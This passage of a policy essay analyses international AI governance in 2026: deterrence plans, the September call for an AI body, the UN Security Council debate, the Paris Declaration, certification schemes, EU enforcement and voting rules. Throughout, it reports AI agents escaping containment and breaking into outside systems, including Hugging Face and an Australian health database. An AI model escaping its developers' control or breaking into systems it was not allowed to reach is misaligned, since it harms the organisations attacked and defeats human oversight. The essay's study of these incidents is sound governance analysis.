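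One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better design. The author argued that even a loose arrangement with open research and mutual deterrence improves on the present one. It probably would if it lasted, but the deterrent may be unstable. The plan has the US and China deliberately enter what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which either can destroy the other's AI chips if it accepts losing its own. The critic points out that a country whose economy relied less on AI could gain a relative advantage by triggering this destruction. An erratic leader could also trigger it for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

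In nuclear deterrence, radar can detect a missile, but there is no comparable signal that an AI project has become too dangerous. Governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree, so neither side could be sure when the other would act. It would help to define a list of violations that people can observe directly, such as blocking inspectors or moving chips without notice.

### Surveillance and the people in charge

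The AI Futures Project's critic also fears what governments would do with the monitoring. Plan A would give them physical access to the unencrypted traffic of almost all AI chips. No more than 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could offer a guarantee that nobody stores a user's questions. Another 100 million could offer a partial guarantee, and up to 100 billion would offer none. At full scale, about one chip in a million would offer the full guarantee. If people come to use AI for business, politics and personal advice, as the plan predicts, a government could read nearly all of it.

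The author who replied thought surveillance would be worse without the plan, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI and the public would know less about it. They also conceded that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share and without its ban on advanced open-weight models. This answers part of the objection but doesn't explain why the plan includes the strictest version. Another commenter on the critique doubted that it would matter, since governments could set up the monitoring and drop the privacy rules.

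Scher and colleagues defend their treaty in a similar way. They accept that authoritarian governments could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but argue that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and joint control as safeguards. How convincing this is depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is. Semafor reports that people who want faster AI development dismissed Plan A's whole premise. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group is "not exactly de-growthers" and wants the benefits without the risks.

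China may also see no need for such a deal. The critic put the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and was unsure whether it would grow, while China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other areas. The plan's author agreed that China would have less reason to join if it caught up, but said the US would then have more reason to want a deal. That is plausible, but it also implies that whichever country is ahead will be reluctant.

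*What Plan A Cannot Verify* makes a different criticism, which applies to any system of gates. In the plan's own failure scenarios, the monitoring works but people ignore it. Regulators defer to the companies, or officials approve a safety case because they want the project to succeed, and better instruments can't fix either problem. Larsen (2026), who co-wrote the plan, acknowledged "tons of uncertainty" in *Plan A* the day after publication and called for competing plans in the same detail.

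### How much delay a roll-out needs

A managed roll-out needs far less control over outsiders than either plan offers. In the example with four stages of six weeks, the governing body was only 75 days short of the time it needed. By the formula for improving methods, outsiders limited to half the leader's compute would need about 230 days to catch up, which is enough time for all four stages. To enforce that limit, inspectors would have to find the largest data centres, which satellites can already detect, but they could mostly ignore groups of 16 or 100 chips.

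The margin disappears if AI speeds up AI research. If methods improved twice as fast, so that the compute needed fell ninefold a year, the same outsiders would catch up in 115 days. The coalition would then have to hold them to about a third of the leader's compute, and a breakthrough like the transformer or theft of the weights could still end the lead suddenly. Even this modest version would need China to accept limits on its largest data centres while an American system went through its stages, or the US to do the same for a Chinese one.

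## The 2026 call for an international AI body, and who stayed out

Neither the United States nor China signed governments' main 2026 appeal for an international AI body. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published it on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) reported in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Støre recruited at least one other leader by text message, and that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed within ten minutes.

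### What the leaders asked for

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is a short text that contains three requests. Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

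The call is vague. The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing, though only a government can make a test mandatory. They didn't say what the thresholds would be, or what states could decide once they had met. "Enable verification" might mean sending inspectors, or only publishing a method for others to use. The text includes no power for the new institution to refuse a release. This vagueness probably helped, since a government could sign within days without committing to a particular design.

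The first version listed leaders or ministers from 20 countries, along with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Eleven are European countries: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. When the Dutch government published the text the next day, the list had 21 countries. Zeff and colleagues described the group as a club of Western leaders, which slightly understates its geographic range, though the first list had nobody from Latin America.

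As Stanciuc pointed out, the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. The leading developers are in the US and China, so the signatories were mostly asking for control over companies in other countries. They do have some bargaining power, because the EU is a very large market. Germany and the Netherlands are also among the four states that MacAskill included in his jointly owned project because the supply of advanced chips depends on them. But only four of the project's nine founders were on the first list of signatories.

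### The Security Council on 23 September

Two days after the call appeared, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 statements at that month's General Assembly mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

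Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solutions. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reported that he also called for licensing of frontier AI and rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." Anthropic's six-week training delay suggests he is right about short delays, but a company that stopped for a year would probably lose its lead, so it would want its rivals to be bound to stop too.

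Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies shouldn't build systems without strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe. Taken literally, this is a stricter requirement than any government has imposed, because it applies before a system exists. Altman didn't say who should judge the evidence, but Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that the most important decisions must go through governments "accountable to the people they serve".

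Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted to begin with agreements so narrow that every country could support them, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common tests for loss of control and misuse, a system for notifying other states of serious incidents, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

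Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July, and he drew a different lesson from the attack. He thought the greatest danger was an imbalance of power, between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He called for mandatory sharing of full records of what agents do, and for more open-source AI. His argument counts against any managed roll-out, since each early stage gives a powerful system to some people and withholds it from others. A governing body could reduce the imbalance by giving defenders from many countries access first, but publishing the weights would give attackers access at the same time.

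The governments disagreed more sharply than the people who briefed them. 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted AI's abilities to grow no faster than people's capacity to understand and control the risks, and wanted states to write the rules together at the UN. Russia's delegate thought each state should decide on its own controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said rapid progress was no reason to pause, and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

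That was settled American policy by then. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June the State Department's Jacob Helberg had urged countries to see AI as an opportunity and to pursue "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, through partnerships among free-market economies. A reasonable worry behind the American position is that if a new body gave each country one vote, states with no frontier developers could hold back American companies while losing little themselves. But a different voting rule could address that worry, and it leaves open how the US alone would deal with a dangerous Chinese or open-weight model.

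China's position sounds more favourable. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. In the Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also invited states to join the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, an intergovernmental body that China initiated. In November, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he added that states should not stretch the idea of national security too far or put up technological barriers. That remark seems clearly aimed at American controls on chip exports.

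China loses little by supporting the UN, because it has a veto in the Security Council and many developing countries share its complaint about unequal access to technology. Fu did not commit China to letting foreign testers examine a Chinese model before its release. Such a commitment would be a much better sign of what China will accept.

### What changed by December

Three of the six absent powers signed something weaker in Paris on 9 November.

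| State | Position on international control | Signed the Paris Declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against global governance | No |
| China | For the UN as main channel; promotes its own organisation in Shanghai | No |
| United Kingdom | Wants to broker an agreement through the G20 | Yes |
| France | For common rules and a global mechanism under the UN | Yes |
| Japan | – | Yes |
| India | – | No |

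The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as endorsing it. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, three of the largest American developers, although the US government had not endorsed it. Google and Meta are not on the list.

The declaration promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public store of testing tools and results, and better reporting of incidents. Developers also commit to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, a period before release that many proposals leave out. But they need to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and national authorities set or recognise the standards they must meet. The signatories agreed to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help, but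 not to create a body.

In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version, published a day later with three more states, adds verification to that list. This addition matters because, without verification, rivals would have to trust each other to follow the rest of the declaration.

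Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement while the UK holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. All six of the absent powers belong to the G20, which gives it an advantage over the September coalition. The G20 has no permanent staff and works by consensus, so it could agree on principles or call for a new body but could not itself inspect anything. On 12 November the UK and Norway agreed to look for ways to make their initiatives reinforce each other. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that this creates no legal obligations.

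The US has accepted one arrangement with China, its main rival, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as a narrow deal on AI incidents. A channel of this kind is easy to accept because neither side gives up control of a model or lets anyone inspect it. It could still prevent a disaster. If an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for an act of war unless someone in Washington told them otherwise and they believed it.

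Governments can share only what they know through the channel. Anthropic didn't notice its January break-out until August, so for seven months the US government could not have learned about it from the company. The channel therefore needs domestic rules that make developers search their records and report quickly if it is to be useful. Even then, a government may keep quiet about an incident that reveals a secret capability.

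Some of the pressure on Washington comes from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted governments to be able to slow this research, but did not ask them to do so. The US could support this effort and still object to global governance, because tools for checking what a data centre is doing would be just as useful for a treaty between two countries.

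### Five kinds of body

People who call for "an international AI body" can mean anything from a committee that writes reports to an organisation that holds the models.

| Kind of body | What it receives | What it can do about a dangerous model | Example or design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Evidence | Warn governments | The UN's panel on AI |
| Standard-setter | Test methods and results | Recommend rules for national regulators | The council that harmonises drug trials |
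| Certifier of regulators | Access to national regulators | Declare a country's regulation inadequate, so that others restrict trade with it | Trager and colleagues' proposal |
| Inspectorate | Access to data centres or models | Report a violation | The IAEA |
| Custodian | Custody of the weights and the release decision | Refuse or withdraw release | MAGIC, Intelsat for AGI |

The weakest kind of international body already exists. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). The panel can work quickly, and had published an account of the July break-in at Hugging Face by the time the 2026 General Assembly opened. The Dialogue brings together all 193 member states. It first met in Geneva in July, within about six weeks of a G7 summit where AI executives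 joined the leaders (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). A universal forum is fairer to small countries, but rival powers can attend it without changing their policies.

The September call describes a body that would set standards and may have some of an inspectorate's functions. On the most generous reading, developers would give access for testing but keep ownership, custody and the release decision, subject to their own governments. Carney's suggested "technology stability" body, which would help set norms and constraints, sounds similar. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, went slightly further in November by asking for a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). None of them proposed a custodian, so no government has publicly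 backed a full managed roll-out through these initiatives.

The power to convene states may be the most achievable part of the call. The Security Council's permanent members can veto substantive decisions but not procedural ones such as holding a meeting. An automatic meeting would also bring governments together before a release instead of after an accident. It would work best if the threshold and the test for it were fixed in advance. Otherwise, a state whose company was about to cross the threshold could spend the available weeks disputing whether it had.

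### Certifying countries

An international body could have real influence over releases without inspecting companies. In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries. It would set minimum standards for how states regulate AI and audit their regulators. Member states would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries the chips needed to build AI. Belfield's plan for national release gates includes the same chip sanction.

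Civil aviation works somewhat like this. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets standards and audits national regulators. The American regulator assesses for itself whether a country meets the standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add new services to the United States. Most countries want access to American airports, so they have a reason to regulate properly.

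Certification can give a developer reason to delay a release everywhere, whereas an ordinary product rule delays it only where the rule applies. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, 30 of it inside a bloc of certified countries, and waiting six months to release a model would cost it a fifth of its income in each place where it waits. If the bloc only requires a wait before sales on its own territory, the developer releases the model elsewhere at once and loses 6. Under certification, the bloc would exclude the developer unless its home country made it wait everywhere. Waiting would then cost the developer 20 and exclusion would cost it 30, so it would prefer to wait. If only 15 of its income came from the bloc, it would prefer exclusion.

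So the size of the bloc matters a great deal, and the absences do the most damage by reducing it. In aviation, the United States helps enforce the standard and is the market others can't afford to lose, but in AI it is home to the leading developers and opposes any international standard-setter. A government might also accept large losses in its companies' sales to keep a military lead. And the bloc would have to carry out its threat, even though excluding an American model would immediately hurt its own hospitals and companies that relied on it, while hackers could keep using the model from abroad.

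Certification suits countries in the middle better, because a state with one or two ambitious developers and large exports would have good reason to copy the bloc's rules. If the US and China also joined, auditors could examine each regulator's work without handling either country's model weights. Both governments would accept this much more readily than a joint custodian.

### What the EU can already do

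The EU comes closest to a working multi-state authority over AI releases. Its AI Act applies in 27 countries, and the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models directly. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model, restrict its sale or order the developer to withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

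No single member state can veto these decisions, and a developer can challenge them in the EU's courts. But the AI Act lets developers release general-purpose models without the Commission's approval, whereas medicines need approval before release. The Commission can intervene if it sees a problem with a model.

The first serious test concerns models that escaped before or during testing. Euronews reported in October that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into both companies, possibly that month.

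Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover what happened. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, which it defines as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data about a system. The agents reached the real world when they broke into other organisations' computers, but in the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, the developers believed that their agents were contained. A company could therefore argue that a test it believed was contained remains exempt even if the agents escaped. That would be a perverse result, and the argument is weaker for any model that was already on sale in the EU when it escaped.

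However the dispute ends, the exemption shows that a rule covering only releases can leave closed testing unregulated. An international body would need authority over tests as well as releases, at least for the most capable models.

The EU is also a poor guide to how quickly rival states could build something similar. Its members had shared a market and a court for decades before they gave the Commission power over AI. They are mostly allies, and few have a frontier developer to protect. The Commission can keep a model out of Europe, but a developer may sell it everywhere else first.

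### Votes and vetoes

A body that could refuse a release would need a voting rule, and someone would object to each of the obvious ones. If every UN member had one vote, a two-thirds majority would take 129 states, and the 129 smallest have only about 8% of the world's people. If votes were proportional to population, India and China would together have more than a third of them. Votes in proportion to money or computing power would leave the US in charge, which is roughly what MacAskill proposed.

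Large states usually solve this problem by insisting on a veto, which has some merit in a body that approves releases. Suppose five governments judge each system independently, and each approves 90% of safe systems and 30% of dangerous ones. If all five must agree, the body approves 59% of safe systems (0.9⁵) and 0.2% of dangerous ones. If four are enough, it approves 92% of safe systems and 3% of dangerous ones. The veto therefore blocks another third of the safe systems for a small improvement in protection, which might be worth it for publishing weights but not for a trial with a thousand users.

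Real governments would not judge independently, because they would mostly read the same test results. If one missed a fault, the rest would tend to miss it too, so the veto would add less protection than calculated. A government could also use its veto to hold back a rival's product and give caution as the reason.

A veto over withdrawal, which MacAskill's rules would in effect give the US, would be much worse because it could keep a harmful system running. The rules should therefore require a large majority to widen access but let a minority, perhaps two governments out of five, suspend it for a few weeks while testers investigate. The US and China might each fear that the other would abuse this power, but giving each suspension a fixed end limits the damage.

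Excluded countries have a different complaint, because they bear some of the risk whatever the members decide. The September leaders promised to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. To keep that promise, a body would have to offer outsiders a specific benefit, such as early access for the people who defend their hospitals and power grids. Otherwise, outsiders would have good reason to see it as the kind of small circle that Fu criticised.

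A body that included every state would still represent governments, some of which don't represent their people. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed a citizens' assembly chosen by lot. If organisers drew 1,000 people at random from the whole world, about 170 would come from China, slightly more from India and about 40 from the United States. Norway, which helped start the September call, would have roughly an even chance of having no seat.

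Such an assembly would not have the companies' interest in early release or a minister's interest in beating a rival country. However, it would depend heavily on whoever chose its expert witnesses, and members from authoritarian states might be afraid to speak freely. It also couldn't examine secret test results without becoming a target for spies. A thousand people chosen by lot would be badly placed to judge whether a particular model had passed its cyber tests, but they could sensibly decide how much risk is worth taking to get a medicine two years sooner. The governing body could then apply their answer at each stage of release. The American government won't accept a drift toward global governance by diplomats and seems unlikely to accept it from an assembly with 40 Americans in it, so at first the assembly could only advise.
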